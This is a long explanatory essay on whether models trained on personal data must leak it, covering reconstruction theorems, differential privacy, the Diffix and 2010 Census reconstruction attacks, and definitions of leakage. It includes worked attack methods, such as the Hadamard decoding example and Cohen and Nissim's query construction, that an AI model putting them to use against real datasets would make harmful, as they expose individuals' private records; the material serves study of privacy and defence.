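# Must a Useful Model Trained on Personal Data Leak It? What the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery Does and Does Not Imply

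## The law and the argument drawn from it

The fundamental law of information recovery is a principle from the mathematics of data privacy. It is, roughly, that an organisation that releases too many overly accurate answers about a confidential dataset lets outsiders rebuild the individual records in it. Computer scientists worked this out for published statistics, such as census tables and counts of patients with a disease. Hospitals and banks now also release machine-learning models built from the same sort of records. If the law also covers models, a model that has learned anything useful from personal data may have to leak some of that data.

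Suppose a hospital uses chest X-rays from 10,000 patients, each with a diagnosis, to build a program that estimates the chance of pneumonia in a new X-ray. It wants to offer the program to other clinics. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user submits an image and gets back a prediction, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia, without ever seeing a patient's file. But such programs often give slightly more confident predictions for cases from their own training data, so a user who already has someone's X-ray can sometimes work out whether that person was in the hospital's dataset. This may be harmless for a general pneumonia model, but it is more serious for a model that predicts from blood tests how well a cancer treatment will work, because everyone in that training data had cancer.

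The law seems to imply that the hospital can't avoid this by building its model more carefully, at least not without making the model useless.

### The wording of the law

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gave the law its usual wording: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way". Here, a dataset is a table with one row per person, and a query is a question whose answer is a number computed from the whole table. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues) gives the example of the fraction of people in the table who are over six feet tall. Outsiders see only the answers, to which the data holder may have added random noise.

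Answers about large groups can reveal one person's data, as a short example from Dwork and Roth shows. Suppose an outsider knows that Mr X is in a hospital's database and asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait, then how many patients not named X have it. If the answers are 412 and 411, the outsider learns that Mr X has the trait, even though each question covers thousands of people. Adding a few units of noise to each answer would prevent this attack, but an attacker can combine many noisy answers to work around the errors. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker with enough sufficiently accurate answers can recover almost everyone's secret despite the noise.

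In a footnote, Dwork and Roth add that the result applies to every technique for private data analysis, and they point to their section on reconstruction attacks for the proof. But the law as worded contains no numbers, so nobody could prove it in exactly that form. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) makes it precise with several theorems, each of which puts its own figures on "too many" and "overly accurate". One allows errors of 5% but requires an astronomical number of answers. Another requires only about as many answers as there are people, but the errors must be much smaller. The law is a good slogan for this family of theorems, but anyone applying it to something new has to say which theorem they mean.

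Restatements of the law can also drop its conditions. In *Research highlights*, a blog post about attacks on published statistics, Damien Desfontaines starts with both conditions, that the statistics are numerous and reasonably accurate. He then concludes that publishing anything about a dataset brings with it "some kind of inherent privacy leakage". That is a much weaker claim than the spectacular destruction of privacy, so the two may both be true, but the hospital can learn very little from the weaker one about how worried to be.

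### Models, parameters and training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. One of the simplest examples is a straight line, $f(x) = ax + b$, with parameters $a$ and $b$. Fitting a model to data requires a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is for a given record. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Training is the search for parameters that minimize the total loss over all the training records.

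Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, uses a dataset with just two records, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. With squared error, the total loss for a straight line is

$$b^2 + (a + b - 1)^2,$$

which falls to zero at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. So the trained model is $f(x) = x$. Whoever receives the model receives those two numbers, and has to work backwards from them to learn anything about the records.

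A diagnostic network works on the same principle but with a far bigger formula. The networks that Knolle and colleagues used to compare risks across their datasets had about 1.5 million parameters each. Training adjusts such parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on some of the hospital's X-rays, so the final values depend on the patients. Anyone with access to the finished model can submit any X-rays they like and read the predictions.

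The hospital seeks low loss on the training records in order to achieve low loss on patients it has never seen, who come from the wider population. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, measure success by excess risk, which is the gap between a model's average loss over the population and the lowest average loss that any choice of parameters could reach. Ideally, a model narrows this gap by pooling what many patients have in common. A January 2026 MIT News report on research into models trained on health records contrasted such pooling with memorisation, in which the model draws on a single patient's record to produce its output.

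### The argument, and who accepts it

Apply the law to the model and the worry takes this form:

1. Too many overly accurate answers about a dataset reveal its records.
2. A useful model amounts to many accurate answers about its training data.
3. So any useful model leaks its training data.

Line 1 comes from the law. Line 2 is an additional claim. It is somewhat plausible because a model's parameters are numbers computed from the records, and anyone can get as many more numbers as they want by querying a public prediction service.

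Blumenstock and Kohli (2023), in *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services*, make nearly the whole argument. Their subjects include lenders in poorer countries who compute credit scores from mobile-phone data. Starting from the law, they reason that because a model's parameters are statistics computed on training data, attackers can also aim reconstruction attacks at models. They define "statistics" in a footnote as the output of any computation on several people's data, from a median to the training of a complicated model.

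Parameters count as statistics under that definition, but that doesn't mean they are accurate answers in the sense the theorems need, where each query has a true value and the released number is close to it. Blumenstock and Kohli cite a separate paper on attacks against models to support their claim about models, so they aren't relying on the law alone. They also don't assert line 3, because they hold that a technique called differential privacy can block the attacks. At least one simple kind of model is linked to the theorems by more than a definition. Dwork and colleagues list the coefficients of a logistic regression, a basic model for yes-or-no outcomes, among the releases that reconstruction attacks address.

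Other writers reach a similar conclusion through memorisation. Desfontaines, in *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, holds that all but the most basic models retain some of their training data and that an adversary can typically extract it. Popular Science's *Here’s how machine learning can violate your privacy* cites research showing that some problems require memorisation, and suggests on that basis that performance and privacy may be fundamentally at odds. Levi and Dagan prove a result close to line 3. They show that, for one mathematically simple class of learning problems, any training method with low excess risk on every possible population is open to reconstruction on some population. However, the attacker designs that population knowing the training method, which is far more control than an outsider would have over a real hospital.

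Wynne's two-record example points the other way. The line $f(x) = x$ fits $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ perfectly, but it fits $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ just as well, so nobody who holds only the model and its training procedure can tell which pair produced it. *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* (2021) has a more general argument of this kind. Suppose the training data consist of $n$ independent records, each carrying $H$ bits of uncertainty, and the shortest description of the model takes $K$ bits. Someone who learns the model gains at most $K$ bits, so at least

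$$nH - K$$

bits of uncertainty about the data remain. If the model is smaller than the data in this sense, nobody can recover the full dataset uniquely.

The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies to the dataset as a whole and does not protect any particular person. A model could determine one patient's record completely and leave the other 9,999 undetermined. The bound also does not help when the model is larger than the data, since $nH - K$ is then negative. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (And Beyond)* studies very large models of a simplified type and finds that individual training samples become identifiable once the number of parameters far exceeds the number of records multiplied by the number of values in each record.

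*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) raises a more practical objection. It argues that an inference about a person is a real threat only if it is unequivocal, and that attempts to tell who was in the training data very rarely meet that standard with realistic models and data. Knolle and colleagues, publishing three months later, agree in part. Their attacks did little better than guessing when averaged over all patients, but were nearly always right for a small number of them. The objection therefore holds up better for the typical patient than for every patient.

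### Differential privacy

Much of the dispute depends on a definition. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) traces it through a series of papers that followed Dinur and Nissim's attacks, and Cohen and colleagues credit the attacks with leading directly to it. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and puts out a result, which might be a count or a trained model. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for every set $S$ of possible results,

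$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small and $\delta$ is tiny, someone who sees the result can hardly tell whether any given person's record was in the data, whatever else they already know.

For example, adding or removing one patient changes the true count of patients with the sickle cell trait by at most 1. Before answering, the hospital can add random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose curve peaks at zero and falls off on either side in proportion to $e^{-\varepsilon |x|}$. Shifting that curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the noisy count satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.11 and the noise averages about 10 in size. That is 0.1% of a database of 10,000 people, an error most users could tolerate, but it is enough to hide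 the difference between 412 and 411.

Privacy losses accumulate over repeated analyses of the same data, as Blumenstock and Kohli explain. An analysis with parameter $\varepsilon_1$ followed by one with $\varepsilon_2$ gives a combined guarantee of $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. A thousand counts at 0.1 each come to $\varepsilon = 100$, and a factor of $e^{100}$ is no protection. To keep the total at 0.1 by this simple rule, the hospital would have to add noise of about 10,000 to every count, which is about the number of patients in the database. Cleverer methods do much better, but there is still a limit, and Dwork and Roth describe the goal of research on private algorithms as postponing the inevitable for as long as possible.

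Blumenstock and Kohli point out that many differentially private algorithms leave the data unchanged and perturb the output. The common description of differential privacy as adding noise to the data therefore fits only some methods. The Technical University of Munich used that description when it announced the study by Knolle and colleagues, quoting one of the researchers on "small modifications" to the training data (TUM, 2026). The procedure $M$ can also be the training of a model, in which case the guarantee covers every prediction that anyone later obtains from the model.

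### The words that carry the dispute

The argument works only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout. "Too many" and "overly accurate" need defining first, because the theorems attach numbers to them, and without those numbers we cannot tell whether a given model is close to the range where privacy fails.

The word "leak" also needs a definition. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* notes that zero risk is possible only where no information is present. If any risk above zero counts as a leak, line 3 follows almost without the law, because a useful model must contain some information. But if a leak means the recovery of most patients' records, line 3 is a much stronger claim. Dwork and Roth also exclude harm from findings that a study would have reached without the person's data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer and an insurer raises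 a smoker's premiums, for example, they do not count this as a leak of the smoker's data.

The next question is what a model is accurate about. Line 2 requires accuracy about the training data, while the hospital wants accuracy on new patients, so how much of the law carries over depends on how far one kind of accuracy brings the other. The meaning of "useful" also matters, because a model that does well on the average patient may still do badly on rare diseases, where there are few records to pool. The word "any" has to be discussed after that, since a single useful model with a strong privacy guarantee would be a counterexample, and whether one exists depends on how much the guarantee reduces accuracy. Attacks on real models come last, as evidence of which kinds of leak occur in practice.

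## The reconstruction theorems: how many answers, and how accurate

The theorems behind the law all use the same stripped-down database. It holds $n$ people, and each person $i$ has one secret bit $s_i$, which is 1 if, say, the person has the sickle cell trait and 0 otherwise. The attacker already knows who is in the database and wants the bits. A query picks out a subset of the people and asks what fraction of the whole database is in that subset and has a 1. If $b_i$ is 1 for people in the subset and 0 for everyone else, the true answer is

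$$q_b(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i s_i.$$

The data holder releases an answer that may differ from the true one by up to $\alpha$. With 10,000 patients, $\alpha = 0.001$ means every released count is within 10 patients of the truth. The theorems hold however the data holder produces the error, whether by adding random noise, rounding the counts, or choosing each error with the attack in mind.

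Dwork and colleagues call a release blatantly non-private if a single attack recovers at least 90% of the bits, whatever the bits are. This last requirement rules out attacks that just guess the most common value. If only 5% of patients have the trait, an attacker who writes 0 for everyone gets 95% right, but the same guess would fail if most patients had it.

### Answers to every possible query

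Dinur and Nissim's simplest theorem assumes the data holder has answered the query for all $2^n$ subsets. The attacker goes through every possible list of $n$ bits and stops at the first one that matches all the released answers to within $\alpha$. The search always finds such a list, because the true list passes. It remains to show that any other list that passes is nearly the same as the true one.

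The attacker doesn't know which people have a true bit of 1, but the data holder has answered the query for every subset, including the subset of exactly those people. The released count for that subset is within $\alpha n$ of both the true count and the count from the attacker's list, so those two counts differ by at most $2\alpha n$. Since everyone in the subset has a 1, the difference is the number of 1s the attacker has wrongly recorded as 0s. The same argument for the people whose true bit is 0 limits the opposite mistake to $2\alpha n$, so the attacker gets at most $4\alpha n$ bits wrong in total.

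If $\alpha$ is below 1/40, that is fewer than 10% of the bits. An error of 1/40 is very large (250 patients out of 10,000), so the theorem covers even quite inaccurate answers. But the number of queries for 10,000 patients has 3,011 digits, and nobody will ever publish that many statistics. The theorem is more useful as a limit on what a data holder can build. It shows that no procedure can turn a database into a safe object from which analysts could later get accurate answers to any question they thought of. Many statisticians had assumed or hoped that this was possible, according to Dwork and Yekhanin's *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*.

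### About two queries per person

Dinur and Nissim also gave a version that an attacker could carry out. It queries roughly $n \log^2 n$ random subsets, using a coin flip to decide whether to include each person, and then solves a large system of inequalities to find bits consistent with the answers. In 2008, Dwork and Yekhanin replaced the random subsets with carefully chosen ones, which cut the number of queries to about one per person and made the proof much shorter.

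Each of their questions splits the patients into two groups and asks how many more 1s the first group has than the second. An attacker can get this by asking for two ordinary counts and subtracting, so the error is at most twice the error of a single count. (The original attack manages with $n$ queries instead of $2n$, because the second group's count is the total minus the first group's.)

Suppose there are four patients, A, B, C and D, with bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker asks for

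- the total for everyone, which is truly 3,
- A and C minus B and D, truly 1,
- A and B minus C and D, truly −1,
- A and D minus B and C, truly 1.

The data holder adds noise and releases 3.3, 0.8, −1.2 and 1.1. To recover a patient's bit, the attacker adds the answers in which that patient counted positively, subtracts those in which they counted negatively, and divides by 4.

| Patient | Signed sum of the answers | Divided by 4 | Rounded |
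|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 + 0.8 − 1.2 + 1.1 = 4.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 3.3 − 0.8 − 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 3.3 + 0.8 + 1.2 − 1.1 = 4.2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| D | 3.3 − 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.1 = 4.8 | 1.20 | 1 |

All four bits are right. The method works because any two patients are on the same side in exactly half the questions and on opposite sides in the other half. When the attacker adds up the answers for A, everyone else's contribution cancels.

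For larger databases, the splits come from a Hadamard matrix $H$, a square grid of +1s and −1s with the same cancelling property. Applying it twice gives back the original list multiplied by $n$, or $H H = nI$. If the released answers are $y = Hs + e$, where $e$ is the list of errors, then the attacker computes

$$\frac{1}{n} H y = s + \frac{1}{n} H e$$

and rounds each entry to 0 or 1.

How many entries round the wrong way? Let $E = \alpha n$ be the largest error in a single count, measured in people. Each entry of $e$ is at most $2E$, so the squares of the entries add up to at most $4nE^2$. Applying $H$ multiplies this sum of squares by $n$, and dividing the list by $n$ divides it by $n^2$, which leaves at most $4E^2$. A bit can only round wrongly if its entry is off by at least 1/2, and each such entry uses up at least 1/4 of that total. So at most $16E^2$ bits are wrong. As a fraction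 of the database, this is

$$16\alpha^2 n,$$

which is below 10% whenever $\alpha < 1/(13\sqrt{n})$.

For 10,000 patients, the threshold is 1/1,300, or an error of nearly 8 people per count. If no error exceeds 2 people, an attacker with about 20,000 counts gets at most $16 \times 2^2 = 64$ of the 10,000 bits wrong.

The bound $16E^2$ doesn't depend on the size of the database, so with errors of at most 2 people, an attacker would also get at most 64 bits wrong in a database of a million people, given two million counts. To defend against this attack, the data holder has to let the errors grow with the square root of the number of people. Even so, the error as a fraction of the database shrinks as the database grows, at the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate as the sampling error in a survey.

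### More queries, or some very bad answers

An attacker who can ask more questions can put up with more error, but the exchange rate is poor. For $m$ queries on random subsets, Dwork and colleagues give a tolerable error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/n)}{n}}$$

times a constant. To double it, the attacker has to raise the number of queries per person to the fourth power. Starting from 2 queries per person, this means 16, and doubling the error again takes 65,536.

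A data holder could instead give accurate answers to most queries and wildly wrong answers to a few. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed in 2007 that this fails too. For queries that weight each person by a random number, their attack recovers nearly all the bits even if up to about 24% of the answers are wrong by any amount. A much slower attack works as long as a clear majority of the answers are accurate. No attack can work if only half are accurate, since the data holder could answer half the queries from the real database and half from a copy with every bit flipped.

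Dwork and Yekhanin also found an attack that targets one person at a time. Suppose a data holder releases something from which anyone can compute answers, such as a set of tables, and three-quarters of all possible answers are within 2 of the truth. The attacker asks 330 questions, each of which gives every patient a whole-number weight between 0 and 330 and asks for the weighted total of the bits. From the answers, the attacker can recover any chosen patient's bit with a probability of at least 3/4, however large the database is, and repeating the attack raises that probability. However, an error of 2 is tiny for totals with weights that large, and Dwork and Yekhanin call this the weakest aspect of the result.

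### Why the choice of queries matters

The Hadamard attack succeeds because changing many of the bits always changes some of the answers by a lot. Some other sets of queries of the same size don't have this property.

Suppose the hospital sorts its 10,000 patients by age and publishes the number of 1s among the $k$ youngest, for every $k$ from 1 to 10,000. If the counts are exact, the attacker can recover everyone's bit by subtracting each count from the next. But a database whose bits run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on disagrees about every patient with one whose bits run 0, 1, 0, 1, and yet their counts never differ by more than 1. If the hospital releases numbers halfway between their counts, every answer is within half a person of the truth for both databases, and no attacker can tell which is real. So an error of half a person is enough to prevent reconstruction here, compared with nearly 8 people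 for the Hadamard queries.

The quantity that separates these cases is called partial discrepancy. Let $B$ be the matrix with one row for each query, and let $z$ be the difference between two lists of bits, so that each entry of $z$ is −1, 0 or 1. For a chosen fraction $\beta$, the partial discrepancy is

$$\min_{z}\ \max_{j}\ |(Bz)_j|,$$

where the minimum is over every $z$ with at least $\beta n$ nonzero entries. In words, it is how far apart the counts must be, on at least one query, for two databases that disagree about at least $\beta n$ people. Two databases that both fit the released answers can't have counts more than $2\alpha n$ apart. If the partial discrepancy is larger than that, then any list that fits the answers has fewer than $\beta n$ mistakes, and the attacker only has to find one. If it is smaller, two very different databases fit the same answers, and no attack can reliably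 get its error rate below $\beta/2$.

Partial discrepancy is hard to compute, so researchers often use the least singular value of $B$, written $\sigma_{\min}$, which is the smallest factor by which $B$ can stretch a list of numbers. With $m$ queries, an attack that undoes $B$ and rounds the result gets at most a fraction

$$\frac{4\alpha^2 n m}{\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

of the bits wrong. For the Hadamard matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$ is $\sqrt{n}$, and for the counts sorted by age it is only about 1/2. In the second case, the formula guarantees 90% recovery only if the errors are below about 0.08 of a person.

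Hadamard queries are artificial, and no hospital would publish the answers to them by accident. But Dwork and colleagues describe work by Kasiviswanathan and others that uses singular values to attack more ordinary releases, including regression coefficients and tables that cross the secret bit with several public attributes. The number of published statistics must again exceed the number of people by some constant factor. That isn't hard to reach, since 200 yes-or-no attributes per patient give 19,900 pairs to tabulate.

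### What the theorems leave open

None of these results apply to a hospital that publishes 100 counts about its 10,000 patients. Each count is a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so it carries at most about 13.3 bits. All 100 together carry at most about 1,330 bits, far fewer than the patients' 10,000 secret bits, so even exact counts can't determine everyone's bit. They might still determine some patient's bit, as two counts did in Mr X's case.

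The theorems also don't cover errors well above the thresholds. For large databases, Dwork and colleagues report that differentially private methods, which provably prevent reconstruction, can answer a batch of queries with errors not much larger than the level at which reconstruction stops working. However, averages too noisy for reconstruction can still reveal who was in the data.

A data holder who releases many accurate answers may still be safe from reconstruction if the queries don't separate individuals, as with the slightly noisy counts by age. This defence is fragile when outsiders choose the queries.

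### The attack on Diffix

Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak, sat between outside analysts and a confidential database. It let the analysts choose their own counting queries, answered an unlimited number of them, and added a little random noise to each answer. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks on Diffix. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) describes one of the two attacks that succeeded.

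The attack targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. The attackers knew the client numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status, such as "C". To reduce the number of queries, they attacked only the 73 clients numbered between 2000 and 3000.

The main obstacle was asking about random subsets. Diffix added more noise for each condition in a query, so listing a subset's members one by one would have made the answer too noisy to use. Cohen and Nissim instead selected subsets by doing arithmetic on the client numbers. A typical query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and counted only the clients for whom a certain digit of the result passed a simple test. This picks out a fairly random group with a very short description. With these queries, the noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4.

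Cohen and Nissim collected 3,500 answers and used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the bits that minimised the total error. They repeated this on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans. In all four cases, they recovered every loan's status.

This result does not follow from the Hadamard theorem. For 73 people, the theorem's threshold is an error of about 0.66 of a person, and the typical error in Diffix was about six times larger. But the theorem assumes the worst possible errors, while Diffix's noise was random and tended to average out over 48 queries per loan. In Cohen and Nissim's simulations with 100 records and the same noise, accuracy rose with the number of queries, passing 95% at 1,150 and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% only when the standard deviation of the noise reached 7.

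The attack required knowing the client numbers in advance. In a separate simulation, Cohen and Nissim used the same method to identify which of 100 possible numbers belonged to real clients, finding 11 of the 12 with no false positives. Aircloak confirmed the original attack and restricted the query language in response. Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fix when they wrote the paper.

### The 2010 Census

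The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 308,745,538 people. Before computing them, it swapped some households between locations to protect people who stood out. The counts it published from the swapped file were exact, so $\alpha$ was zero relative to that file. Many of these counts were for single census blocks, which can have just one resident.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of them Census Bureau staff, tried to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Every count is a sum over the records, so they could write the tables as equations with whole-number unknowns and use standard software to solve them. The smallest blocks don't require software. For a South Dakota block with one resident,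 one table gives the person's race, another gives sex and age band, and another gives ethnicity.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to early results from this project because a practically infinite number of different reconstructions fit the tables. The objection raises a fair question, and partial discrepancy is the theoretical version of it. Abowd and colleagues answered it by computing, for each block, the largest share of records that could differ between any two reconstructions that fit. In 70% of the blocks, home to 97 million people, the share was zero, so only one set of records fits the tables, and an outsider can confirm this from public data alone. Over the whole country, at most 20.1% of records could differ. These figures group ages into 38 bands, and exact ages are much less certain.

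The number of tables mattered, as one would expect from the theorems. When the team left out two of the 34, the number of people with a unique reconstruction dropped from 97 million to 83 million.

Where several reconstructions fit, an attacker may still be able to tell which records are more likely to be real. Dick, Dwork and colleagues present a method for ranking records this way in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) disputes the method's value, reporting that the chance of a rare reconstructed record being real is almost zero.

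### Did it beat guessing?

Reconstructed records have no names, so Abowd and colleagues added them by matching the records on block, sex and age to commercial databases of the kind anyone could have bought in 2010. They then checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred against the real census responses. They made 166 million matches and got 68 million of them right.

An attacker could guess many people's attributes correctly without any reconstruction, because American census blocks tend to be racially homogeneous. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes a simulation of this by Ruggles and Van Riper. They filled imaginary blocks with people of random age and sex, and assumed that a guess of the block's majority race would be right 78% of the time, as it is on average. About 41% of their records matched on every attribute, compared with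 45% for the Bureau's attack.

Defenders of the Bureau's work objected to the method. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) argues that the simulation measured the chance that a random block contains somebody of a given age and sex. Abowd and colleagues add that it allowed many records to match the same person. But their own comparison with guessing supports the critics for the country as a whole. The table gives the percentage of matches for which each method got race and ethnicity right, first using the commercial data and then assuming an attacker who knows everyone's correct address, sex and age. The "most exposed" people do not share the most common race and ethnicity in their block, are the only person there of their sex and age band, and live in a block with a unique reconstruction.

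| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, correct data | Most exposed, commercial data | Most exposed, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's commonest group | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess at random in proportion to the block's groups | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

With commercial data, guessing the most common group was more accurate than the reconstruction, so the tens of millions of correct matches are weak evidence of a privacy failure. For the most exposed people, though, the reconstruction was right about 95% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing the most common group and 21% for guessing at random. Guessing the most common group was almost certain to score low here, because it fails for anyone outside that group. Random guessing is a fairer comparison, and the reconstruction still did far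 better.

The 95% is somewhat less dramatic because, even with correct data, the attack matched only 2.4 million of the about 3.4 million people in the most exposed group. The team also used the confidential responses to decide who belonged in that group, whereas a real attacker would have to pick targets from the reconstruction alone.

The accuracy of the reconstructed data depends on how precisely age must match. Abowd and colleagues found that 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched a real response when they required the exact age, and 91.9% when they used age bands. Ruggles has argued that an attacker would soon give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data are incorrect, but most are incorrect only when the exact age is required.

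Another criticism is that the reconstruction was too easy to count as an attack. According to *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), simple arithmetic on a few tables is enough to reconstruct most blocks, and the vulnerable people are still safe because the tables came from swapped data. Abowd and colleagues agree that reconstruction is often easy, but consider this a reason to worry more. The claim about swapping is harder to defend, because they checked the 95% against the original, unswapped responses.

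For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack's success rate on the most exposed people fell to about 22%, roughly the same as random guessing. Swapping the records of half of all homes lowered it only to 76%. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* counters that anyone can still infer race and ethnicity from data protected by the new system, and with better precision than the Bureau's original attack achieved. Both results can be true, because the critics count everything an outsider can infer about a person, while the Bureau counts only what the outsider could not have inferred if that person had never filled in the form.

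### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited "noise infusion" in every statistical product from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Agencies must now prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The order makes accuracy a primary objective and does not mention reconstruction. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, point out that it moves the rules closer to those of the 1980 census, which the Census Bureau had called insufficient based on its simulated attacks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau can no longer use its methods from either 2010 or 2020.

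The 2020 results are also still being challenged in court. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), which opposes the ban, recounts the lawsuits. America First Legal, a conservative group, sued in 2025 to invalidate the 2020 census, partly on the grounds that differential privacy had distorted the state populations that determine seats in Congress, though the Bureau had not used differential privacy for those totals. Courts dismissed the case twice, and in August 2026 the group asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

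Coarsening includes rounding, and the theorems apply to rounding errors as they do to any other error. Rounding every count to the nearest multiple of 5 changes it by at most 2 people. With 10,000 people and 20,000 well-chosen counts, a reconstruction would then get at most 64 bits wrong. So under the new rules, most of the protection has to come from publishing fewer and broader statistics. The Bureau expects small areas and small population groups to lose the most detail. It plans to release trial data in mid-2027, before choosing a method for the 2030 census.

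## What counts as a leak

People use "leak" for at least five different things that can follow from releasing a model. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with the hospital's pneumonia model as the example.

| Sense of "leak" | Example | What "any useful model leaks" then claims |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the data | Training on different patients would have produced different parameters | A model that learned from its data was affected by its data |
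| Population inference | An insurer uses the model to estimate the risk of someone who has never been to the hospital | A useful model is informative about people in general |
| Membership inference | An outsider finds out that Mr X was one of the 10,000 patients | Outsiders can tell who was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | An outsider who has most of Mr X's record works out his diagnosis, with more success than if the hospital had left him out of the data | Outsiders can fill in the gaps in patients' records |
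| Extraction or reconstruction | An outsider recovers whole X-rays, or most patients' diagnoses | Outsiders can rebuild the training data |

The theorems behind the fundamental law are about the last row. People who conclude that any useful model leaks don't always say which row they mean.

### Dependence on the data

Suppose the model's parameters had the same probability distribution whatever records the hospital trained it on. The hospital could then have used another 10,000 patients, or invented some, and nobody could tell by examining the model. Such a model might still be useful if its designers had built in knowledge from medical textbooks, but it would have learned nothing from the patients. So the parameters of any model that has learned from its data depend on that data, and in this sense line 3 of the argument is trivially true.

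Differential privacy leads to the same conclusion if we set both of its parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, to zero. Adding or removing one record then can't change the probability of any output. We can turn any dataset into any other by adding and removing records one at a time, so each output must have the same probability for every dataset. A useful private method's output has to depend on the data, so $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ must be above zero.

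*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about the data that users send to an online prediction service, rather than the training data. The users first convert their data into a form that is supposed to reveal only the answer to one question, such as whether a face is smiling. If the data never determine the answer with complete certainty, the only conversions that reveal nothing extra are constant or completely random, so here too requiring exactly zero leakage rules out usefulness.

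A definition of "leak" this weak doesn't distinguish a model that has learned a thousandth of a bit about each patient from one that stores their files.

### Dalenius's goal

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the more demanding standard that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) shows that no useful release can meet this standard in general, because of what outsiders may already know.

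In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells them fairly little until they look up the average and can work out her exact height. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006), which contains an earlier version of the result, points out that they can do this whether or not Terry Gross is in the database.

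The general proof replaces the remark about height with a coded message. Suppose the release lets users work out some answers they could not have predicted, written as a string of bits, say 0110. A helper who knows the database also knows a secret about someone, say 1011. The helper flips each bit of the secret wherever the answers have a 1, which gives 1101, and sends the result to an outsider. If every string of answers was equally likely beforehand, the outsider learns nothing from 1101 alone, because it could have come from any of the 16 possible secrets. But with the release, the outsider can work out 0110, flip the same bits back and read the secret.

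Real answers aren't perfectly random, so Dwork and Naor distil them into a shorter, almost perfectly random string. If the release contains random noise, the helper and the outsider may see slightly different answers, but a form of error correction lets them arrive at the same string. If the helper can find a secret to pass on, the attack takes little computation, so a data holder can't dismiss it on computational grounds.

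This attack is far-fetched in practice, since a helper who knows the secret and wants the outsider to have it could just tell them. Dwork and Naor call the attacker "arguably contrived" and say that the result is no reason to give up on limiting disclosure. It does show that Dalenius asked for too much. Encryption can meet a similar standard because only the intended reader has the key. With a statistical database, the analyst and the attacker may be the same person, so any useful information the analyst gets is also available to the attacker.

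The proof also applies when the release is a model's predictions instead of a table of averages, as long as outsiders couldn't have predicted them in advance. So by Dalenius's standard, every useful model can leak information, including one trained with differential privacy, and the information can be about people who were never patients.

### Harm without the person's record

The side information can be ordinary. In the example of the smoker whose insurance premiums rise, the insurer only needs to know that the person smokes. Dwork (2011) adds that the smoker may also benefit from the study, since its finding leads her to join a programme to quit.

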